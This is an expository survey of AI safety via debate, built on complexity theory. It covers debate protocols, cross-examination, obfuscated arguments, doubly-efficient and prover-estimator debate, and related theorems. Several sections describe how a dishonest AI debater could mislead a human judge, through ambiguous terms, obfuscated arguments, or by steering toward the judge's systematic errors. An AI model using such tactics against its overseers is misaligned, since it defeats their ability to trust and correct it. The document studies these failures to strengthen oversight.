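This defence is harder to make because the theorem's standard for success is only 50.01% accuracy. Suppose 1% of situations involve unbreakable codes, and a program is right half the time on those and 90% of the time on the rest. Overall it is right 89.6% of the time, far above that standard. A few hard situations therefore aren't enough for the defence, since the theorem rules out even a tiny advantage over chance.

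Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of current systems by saying that their likeness to people disappears under rigorous tests. Such failures may show that a system thinks differently from a person, but not that it does no better than chance. They also say that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", which is compatible with high accuracy. With 2^100 possible situations, a program that matched people in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10^28.

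*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process, Guerzhoy argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is less convincing than his original objection, because evolution didn't have to match a given distribution of behaviour, and an intractable problem can have easy instances, and ours might be one of them. Neither paper shows that machines can learn to behave like people in every respect, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved it.

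### Ways round worst-case hardness

Researchers often find ways to solve NP-hard problems in practice, but the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far when it claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. The post argues that the theory's results mainly concern fully general solutions in the limit.

Modern SAT solvers can solve many industrial instances with millions of switches, such as those used to check chip designs. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Companies also use this technology to analyse rules. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company's cloud service called related solvers a billion times a day to analyse policies about who may access what.

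In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to determine whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². This is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, but the computation took only about two days on 800 processor cores.

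Solvers can also fail on problems that look trivial. If no two of 51 robots can share a time slot, 50 slots aren't enough. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps needed to show this by resolution, the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, grows exponentially with the number of robots. A solver needs some way of counting to avoid the problem.

*Smoothed analysis* explains why some methods are fast in practice despite very slow worst cases. The simplex method finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints by moving from corner to corner of the region they allow. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed examples with n variables in which it visits all 2^n corners, or about 10^15 for n = 50. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later proved that adding small random errors to the numbers in any example makes the expected number of steps polynomial, so the slow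 cases depend on exact values that measured data almost never have.

Linear programming, which the simplex method solves, is in P, but smoothed analysis also helps with some NP-hard problems. If the charity has a fixed budget and its projects don't interact, choosing the best ones is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved that solving it takes polynomial time on average when the numbers include random noise. This is little help with Young's constraints, because a logical rule has no numerical values to add noise to. It is also little help against an attacker who controls the exact input.

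Some feature of the problem, called a *parameter*, may also be small. Suppose a manager wants to know whether removing ten of 1,000 robots would eliminate every clash. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten, but an algorithm doesn't have to check them all. At least one robot in any clashing pair must be removed, so the algorithm can try removing each one, then do the same with another remaining clash, up to ten times. This gives at most 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of choices, however many robots there are. Young's modules work for a similar reason, because the search is exponential only in the size of each group.

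A small parameter doesn't always help. Scheduling robots is NP-complete even with only three slots. Theorists also expect that no method for finding ten robots that all clash with one another is as good as the one for removing ten, because the exponent on the total number of robots seems to grow with the size of the group.

Approximation works well for the charity's budget problem. A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee at least 99% of the greatest possible benefit, or 99.9% with more computation. Approximation works less well for Young's constraints. If each constraint offers three alternatives, a random reading meets seven eighths of them on average, because only one of the eight combinations of meanings breaks each constraint. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee meeting even 88% of the constraints, even when some reading meets them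 all. A reading that breaks an eighth of the constraints may be useless if one of the broken constraints is the rule against helping to make weapons.

Cryptography depends on problems on which all these approaches fail. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on almost every randomly generated instance, since a code that was hard to break only in the worst case would protect hardly anyone. One example is finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. In 2020, a team factored an 829-bit product using about 2,700 years of processor time, and keys in common use have 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit product can be written as a SAT instance no larger than some industrial instances that solvers handle, but no known solver can finish it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it probably isn't NP-hard.

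## What a human judge can decide by watching two AI systems debate

A person who listens to two experts disagree can sometimes settle a question she could neither answer nor check alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through such debates. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

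Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, then changes her mind again when Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and skips many others, such as the weather and the beaches. Irving and colleagues argue that strong debaters would choose the decisive line, so one debate is evidence about all the arguments they could have had. Similarly, a beginner who can't evaluate a single move in Go can still tell which of two professionals won by counting the score.

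### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she says 97 primes are below 512 and 76 are from 512 up. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong. Bob picks the second, which should be 75. Alice splits it into 38 primes from 512 to 767 and 38 from 768 up, and Bob again picks the second, which should be 37.

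Each round halves the range, so after ten rounds it contains a single number. If that number is 1,001, Alice has to claim that it is prime, and the judge can confirm that it is 7 × 143. The judge only has to check some additions and test one number. For primes below 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds, although the range contains about 10^30 numbers. If Alice gives the true count every time, Bob can't win no matter which half he picks.

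Debaters can settle a dispute about a long computation by narrowing it to a single step. Alice describes the state of the computer halfway through, Bob picks the half that he says contains an error, and they repeat this on the chosen half until only one step is left. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. This works only if the state is short enough to write down.

### Each statement adds a quantifier

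To measure the power of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Without any statements from the debaters, the judge can decide the problems in P. If one debater can make one statement, it can supply a certificate, such as a timetable, for the judge to check, so the judge can decide the problems in NP.

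A judge can decide more when the debate includes a second statement. Suppose a warehouse manager wants a delivery plan that still works if any ten of her 50 robots break down. Alice proposes a plan, Bob names ten robots, and the judge simulates the day without them. There are about ten billion groups of ten, but the judge checks only the one Bob considers worst. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when there is a plan such that, for every group of ten, the plan works without that group. Logicians call "there is" and "for every" quantifiers. If Alice may also reassign the remaining robots after the breakdowns, her second statement adds another "there is".

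Problems with n alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is", make up the n-th level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, and NP is the first level. A debate with n statements can settle any problem at level n. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, because every such problem reduces to the game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a SAT instance. Alice and Bob can play that game as a debate, and the judge only has to check the conditions at the end. These debates can't settle any problem outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out who would win.

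The result assumes that both debaters play optimally. If Bob names the wrong ten robots, Alice can win with a bad plan. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE. They take the theorem as a sign that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, could limit debate.

### Cross-examination

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates at OpenAI in which people played the AI systems. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics question and the other for a wrong one. The aim was for judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In the early debates, which had few rules, even able judges who spent about an hour were unreliable.

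Dishonest debaters often took advantage of ambiguous words. One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together doesn't. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning of "iceberg" that made that step true.

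Barnes and colleagues therefore allow *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack. If it answers that "iceberg" means only the ice, the questioner can attack the step where that meaning fails. If different copies give different answers, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggest substitutes such as teams of two, with one member out of the room.

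Cross-examination extends the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In the earlier example of a warehouse with 10^30 robots, a page of code determines which robots clash. Suppose Alice falsely says that a timetable with three slots exists. The timetable would be too long to write down, so Bob has to ask about particular robots. Whenever he asks about two that clash, she can put them in different slots, even if her answer contradicts her earlier ones.

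With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about the first robot and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows about the other question, so their answers have to come from a single fixed timetable. Every timetable puts at least one clashing pair in the same slot. Bob asks about that pair, and the judge runs the code to confirm that they clash. If the copies answer at random, Bob can repeat his questions until he gets the answers he needs. The argument assumes that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will answer.

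### What other training schemes can reach

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares debate with other ways of training AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It assumes a supervisor who can do any polynomial-time task and can consult the model during training. A training scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the supervisor has a strategy that makes any optimally trained model answer correctly. The table gives Hubinger's results, along with later improvements for amplification and reward modelling.

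| Scheme | How it works | Class reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model copies a person's answers | P |
| Debate | Two models argue before a person | PSPACE |
| Amplification | The model copies the answers a person gives with the model's help | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person scores the model's answers with the model's help | EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts a person's answer, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXP |
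| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can question earlier copies of each other | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | Messages can refer to texts too long for the person to read | All decidable problems |

The proof for amplification uses a computer whose memory is a row of cells. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, and such a machine can run any algorithm. Suppose it runs for 2^100 steps. Nobody could follow the whole computation, but a question about any part of it is short, because even 2^100 has only 31 digits.

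Suppose the question is what cell 7 holds at step 1,000. The person asks the model what cells 6, 7 and 8 held at step 999, then applies the machine's rule. If the question is about step 0, she reads the answer from the input. An optimally trained model gives the same answers she would give with its help. She needs no help with step 0, so the model's answers about that step are right. That makes its answers about step 1 right, and so on up to the last step. The model can therefore give the result of the entire computation, even though the person spends only a moment on each question.

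Irving and colleagues had expected amplification and debate to be about equally powerful, because following a polynomially long chain of questions gives PSPACE. The chain in this proof is exponentially long, whereas a debate has only polynomially many statements. With pointers, the person can pass on the machine's entire memory by reference, carry out one step and ask the model what happens from there, so the method extends to any computation that eventually stops.

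Hubinger's results are lower bounds on what each scheme can do. His post listed amplification under PSPACE until a reader sketched a proof that it reaches EXP. Other schemes may also be more powerful than the table suggests, so it isn't a reliable ranking.

### Whether reaching a large class is good news

One reader of Hubinger's post argued that these results are a bad sign because, in practice, we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, so we can't build the optimal models that the proofs describe. The safety arguments for these schemes are also about optimal models, so they don't show that the models we actually train will be safe.

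Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones, but didn't think this counted against the schemes. He thought they also needed guarantees for models that aren't optimal. Another commenter compared the results to a proof that a learning algorithm would find the best policy if it had unlimited data and computing power. No real system meets those conditions, but he would still trust an algorithm with such a proof more than one without.

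That commenter also objected to treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm. People can solve small instances of SAT, an NP-complete problem, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. He found the proof for debate more informative than the others because debate is supposed to work in practice by narrowing down a disagreement, whereas nobody expects a person to supervise an AI system by simulating a computer one cell at a time.

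The reader's argument is correct about the limits of the proofs, but a scheme can be useful without solving anything outside P. A computer can carry out a trillion steps in less than an hour, and a person couldn't check them in a lifetime. If two systems disagree about the result, they can find the disputed step in 40 rounds. Playing this game perfectly requires no intractable computation, although training isn't guaranteed to produce debaters who play it that well.

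### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge can read the entire debate, which may be far more than a person has time to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count the bits the judge has to inspect. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, and the judge chooses which bits of the input and the debate to read. The *debate query complexity* of the question is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always let the honest debater win, however long the debate is.

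Their main method applies to any question that a logic circuit can answer. Alice, who argues for no, writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. Bob then points to one gate. The judge reads his message to find out which gate he means, then reads Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. He also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice's own value for it is yes. Otherwise, Alice wins. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy.)

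Suppose the question is whether an odd number of four switches are on, and the switches read 1, 0, 1, 1. Three are on, so the answer is yes. The circuit has three gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. The first compares switches 1 and 2, the second compares switches 3 and 4, and the third compares the results. The correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1. To make the final output 0, Alice writes 1, 1 and 0. Bob points to the second gate, and the judge sees that she wrote 1 although both its inputs are 1.

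Alice can't avoid this by putting the mistake elsewhere. If her final value is wrong, some gate must be the first with a wrong value. Its inputs are right, so its output doesn't follow from them. If the answer really is no, she can write the correct values, and Bob will find no error.

In a circuit with s gates, Bob needs log₂ s bits to identify a gate, and the judge reads three more bits to check it. With only four switches, a debate isn't worth the effort because the judge could read them all, but doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit. With a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits, 30 from Bob's message and three from the billion that Alice wrote.

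The method also works on the judge's own reasoning. Any PSPACE problem has a debate that a judge can decide in polynomial time, so a polynomial-size circuit can compute the judge's decision. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob points to an error. For an input of n = 1 million bits and a circuit of n³ gates, the judge reads about 63 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the figure at around 20 bits for an input of this size, however complex the problem. But 20 bits is the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input, and their general method may need several times as many.

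A judge who reads O(log n) bits of a debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added advice text of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The proof that such a judge can decide only problems in this class uses a limit on what the judge could ever read. For example, a judge who reads 3 log₂ n bits has fewer than n³ different positions to look at across all possible debates. The debaters can leave out any round that the judge would never read, which makes the debate polynomially long. The judge's rules for choosing positions then fit in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice.

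The same counting gives the lower bound. If a judge reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on those before it, all possible versions of the debate can lead the judge to at most 524,287 different positions in the input. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge would never read some of them and would sometimes be wrong. The judge therefore needs to read at least 20 bits, and in general at least log₂ n when the answer depends on all n input bits. Reading 23 bits is enough to decide whether an odd number of a million switches are on.

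Proving a much higher lower bound for a specific problem would be very hard. A circuit with s gates allows a debate with log₂ s + 3 bits, so if a problem in NP required log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for such problems is about 5n, so proving that a problem needs even these six extra bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. The lack of proven higher bounds is therefore only weak evidence that none are true.

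A judge who tosses coins and accepts an error rate of up to one third can read at most about three bits fewer than the log₂ n minimum. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The two results are consistent because the older one counts only bits of the debate and lets the judge read the whole question. Drucker later gave a version with much shorter debates in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*.

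### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. A dishonest debater can steer the debate towards whatever the judge gets wrong, so a few systematic errors may do more harm than many random ones. Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits with an imperfect judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time.

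The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules probably contributed, because players could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges accept weak arguments for things they already believe, and they leave whether people judge well enough for debate to work as a question for experiments.

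The theorems also apply only to questions with precise answers. If a process involves chance, a debater can mislead the judge even when each step she describes is plausible. Suppose 100 robots each turn left or right at random, and the question is what typically happens. Alice describes a case where they all turn left. Bob can't point to an implausible turn, because each has a probability of one half, but the chance that all 100 robots turn left is about one in 10^30. The debaters could agree on a list of random numbers beforehand, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to predict a chaotic process from such a list.

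Questions about values are harder to make precise. A circuit could include gates that represent a person's judgement, such as whether a reply is rude. If Bob points to one of these gates, the judge only has to make that judgement once, but she has to read everything it depends on, which may be much more than two bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such gates would affect the total.

Finally, the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is wrong. For primes below 2^200, the judge only has to follow 200 rounds of addition and test one number. But the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could carry out. If Bob can't find the error, Alice can win with a false answer, even if she doesn't know where the error is either.

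## Debate when the debaters have limited computing power

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this had happened in OpenAI's debates between people, and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Suppose the question is whether 10,403 is prime. If an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For 10,403 the remainder is 9,296, so Bob knows that the number isn't prime. The test takes only 13 squarings and a few doublings, but it doesn't reveal a factor.

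Alice claims that 10,403 is prime. She says that it has no factor from 2 to 51 and none from 52 to 101. Together, these statements would prove her claim, because every composite number has a prime factor no greater than its square root, which here is just under 102. Her second statement is false, since 10,403 = 101 × 103. To win, Bob has to pick the half of the range that contains 101, then the right quarter, and so on until only 101 is left.

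Bob can easily try every possible factor of a number this small. If N is a 2,048-bit product of two large primes, the test still takes only about 2,000 squarings and the debate about 1,000 rounds. But Bob could always pick the right half only if he could factor N, and no known method can do that in a feasible time. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will see that Alice was right about that number.

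The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking a few steps is unlikely to tell her whether the argument is flawed, because nearly every step of a flawed argument can be right. If only one of 10,000 steps is wrong, she has to check 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

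Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example itself to be a problem, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and give little weight to Bob's failure to find one. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to distinguish them from honest arguments.

A debater can argue for an answer that may be false without knowing where her argument goes wrong. She picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and implies her answer, then supports the claim in the same way. Even if the answer is wrong, after ten repetitions there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten claims are false, so she has probably reached a true claim that she can defend honestly. If she hasn't, she has ten false claims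 to build on.

The honest arguments in these debates were long too. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. Where the judge had to decide, the two sides' probabilities were often close, such as nearly 100% and 96%, and she often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be that certain.

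Researchers have concluded that we can trust a debate only about arguments the debaters could verify with their own computing power. For debaters that run in polynomial time, this limits debate to the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may toss coins. MA is believed to be far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP, the classes that debaters with unlimited computing power can reach.

### Doubly-efficient debate

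*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by considering only computations the honest debater can carry out in full. The debate is about the result of a program with T steps, some of which require a human judgement. The debaters predict these judgements, and only the judge consults real people.

As in the debates about logic circuits, Alice writes down every step and the judge checks only the one Bob disputes. Bob finds that step by running the program himself, and checking it takes at most one human judgement. If the program has a million steps and 10,000 of them are human judgements, a person makes at most one judgement instead of 10,000.

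The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to a person. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. The same method works when Alice has to propose a solution and the program only checks it, although the time bound doesn't include the time needed to find the solution.

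People don't always give the same answer to a question, so a second protocol treats their judgements as random. Suppose an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out any with clear flaws. One debater, Alice, estimates that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study. She and the other debater, Bob, then generate a random number between 0 and 1 that neither can control alone. If the number is at most 0.75, the program continues as though a rater had found a flaw. If Bob thinks the estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls raters. Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

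Small errors in the estimates may add up. Suppose a program makes 100 queries, accepts only if every answer is yes, and gets a yes to each query with probability 99%. It accepts 37% of the time. If Alice lowers every estimate by one percentage point, to 98%, it accepts only 13% of the time.

The theorem uses a number K to measure this risk. A program is *K-Lipschitz* if changing each judgement probability by at most δ changes the program's probability of accepting by at most Kδ. A program that asks one of the 100 questions at random has K = 1, while the program that accepts only if all 100 answers are yes has K = 100. The honest debater's running time is proportional to K²T log T, and the number of human judgements is proportional to K². The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this percentage.

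The number of judgements doesn't grow with T, but it is large. In the published protocol, the judge polls 192d² ln 100 raters, where d is 150K rounded up to a whole number. Even for K = 1, that is about 20 million raters. A more careful analysis could probably reduce this number, but the judge has to detect errors of 1/600, and estimating a proportion that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 350,000 answers.

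Another, more basic problem is that the honest debater has to produce a transcript that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, considers a system that has learned a shortcut in training. The system can use the shortcut quickly, but explaining it in steps that people can check may take about as many steps as there are items in the training data.

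Suppose the system needs a million steps, and each takes another million to justify to a person. The full transcript then has 10^12 steps. The debaters could cut this to two million if Alice justified only the step that Bob challenges, but Bob would have to know which step to challenge. If exactly one of the first million steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, he can't choose, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

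### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each part, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

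The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
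4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule combines them into a verdict on the original claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount. Bob pays whatever she receives, and she pays him if the amount is negative.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

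The payments increase by a fixed factor each round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and makes one subclaim per range, that it contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives her original claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one range contains a factor and that all four are equally likely, which gives each subclaim a probability of 75%. Every draw from his distribution makes one subclaim false, and therefore the original claim false, so Bob is consistent and Alice earns nothing.

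Alice picks a range, says that 75% is too low and divides the range into four again. Bob says that one of the new ranges has a 25% chance of containing the factor. The verdict then equals 1 in 75% of draws, so Alice's average payment is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. They can repeat this until they reach a single number. If Alice has no idea where the factor is, she also gains nothing on average from the final human check.

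Alice could profit if she knew something about where the factor was, but Bob could use the same knowledge to improve his probabilities. The proof uses this idea to construct Bob's probabilities. He starts by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. If Alice has any strategy that can, on average, distinguish his probabilities from the truth, he adjusts them in the direction the strategy indicates. After a limited number of adjustments, no such strategy remains. Each adjustment uses one of Alice's strategies, so Bob's computation is limited relative to hers.

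### Which arguments are stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, with a subclaim for each that it contains no factor. Bob gives her main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one range contains a factor, so he gives each subclaim a probability of 99%. His probabilities are again consistent. Alice knows that every subclaim is true, but whichever she chooses, Bob is wrong by only one percentage point. In the next round, he can spread that error over another 100 subclaims.

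The protocol therefore rewards honest arguments only if they are *stable*. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, f the rule that combines them, and z′ a list in which some answers have been changed at random. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0,

Pr[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every i implies Pr[f(z′) ≠ f(z)] ≤ ρε.

If each answer's chance of being wrong is at most some small bound, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times that bound.

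If an argument needs every subclaim to be true, its rule is f(z) = z₁ and z₂ and … and z_q. Suppose all q subclaims are true and we change one at random. Each subclaim has a 1/q chance of changing, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ must be at least q. For the 100 ranges, ρ is 100.

A majority vote can be much more stable. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To reverse the conclusion, 17 of the 66 have to be wrong. If we choose those 17 at random, each of the 66 has a 17/66 chance of changing, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. But if only 50 studies support the claim, one error reverses the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

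Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when judgements are imprecise, because a conclusion that depends on every one of 100 uncertain judgements deserves suspicion. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because their steps are precise but one wrong step can ruin the proof. The researchers suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

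The main theorem concerns debates with d levels of subclaims, and it has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average earnings to c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the proportion of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more computation.

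The second part holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable, so an unstable argument may make an honest Alice lose the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one. Together, the two parts imply that Alice will be right on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions if training reaches an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply.

This result requires that an honest strategy with stable arguments exist for nearly every question. The conditions on Alice's knowledge and on stability may each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if each condition fails on at most one question in about 410,000.

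The bound on Bob's computation is also large, on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² operations, where n is the length of the question and each operation may consult Alice's strategy. For the equilibrium result, η has to be as small as ε/ρ^(d+1), so the bound grows as ρ^(2d). Examining the full tree of subclaims takes about q^d steps, so the bound improves on this only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 subclaims at each level, and at q = 17 the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 2 × 10^15. This is only an upper bound, so a trained estimator might need far fewer operations.

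The proof also does not give developers a way to build Bob. Each adjustment compares his probabilities with the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to find. The proof shows only that a fairly small Bob exists, so developers have to hope that training finds one.

### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

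Their measure, *fractional block sensitivity*, is equivalent to ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He chooses the weights to make their sum as small as possible, while every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum is ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her claim, Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, because the conclusion is reversed only if at least 17 of them are wrong. If her conclusion is false, a subclaim picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17/66 chance of being false. Bob doesn't have to know which studies are bad or be able to evaluate one.

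With three levels of subclaims, a false claim has at least a (17/66)³, or 1.7%, chance of leading to a false statement at the bottom. About 175 debates therefore give a 95% chance of catching Alice, whereas the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. With d levels, each debate catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d), so the number of debates needed depends on the argument's sensitivity, ρ, rather than on the number of subclaims. If every subclaim were necessary, ρ would be 99 and random checks would save no work.

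Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol whatever the opponent does, and this guarantee holds for each question. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy. Bob also has a much easier task than in prover-estimator debate because he only has to calculate the weights. But an honest Alice still has to answer every subclaim correctly, and the judge has to hold many debates because a dishonest Alice could win 98% of them in the example.

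Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if questions are its only source of information about human judgement. In the example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 53 questions. This total includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only one question but Bob has to work through the whole transcript. A better protocol would have to use some regularity in human judgement, such as the answer to one question helping to predict the answer to another.

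### Debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge

All these results assume that the debaters already know, or can predict, how the judge will respond to an argument. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop this assumption. They think that even very capable AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, and that the systems' main advantage over people will probably be what they have learned about the world. They therefore ignore computing time and count the mistakes that debaters make while learning.

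In each round of the model, the debaters receive a yes-or-no question. The Proposer answers it and argues for that answer, the Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The judge follows a fixed rule, and the debaters have a list of possible rules but don't know which one the judge uses. The rule also determines the right answer, which is the one the Proposer can defend against every possible reply. A mistake is a wrong answer from the Proposer. Nobody tells the debaters when this happens, and the verdict may be wrong too if they argue badly.

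The main theorem gives the smallest number of mistakes that debaters can guarantee not to exceed when they cooperate to minimise mistakes and don't randomise. Lechner and colleagues call this number the *debate learning dimension* of the list of rules. It equals the number of mistakes that an imaginary adversary could force by choosing the questions and the verdicts, as long as at least one rule fits all the verdicts. At the end, the adversary reveals whichever remaining rule makes the most of the debaters' past answers count as mistakes. If the dimension is infinite, no such debaters can guarantee a finite number of mistakes.

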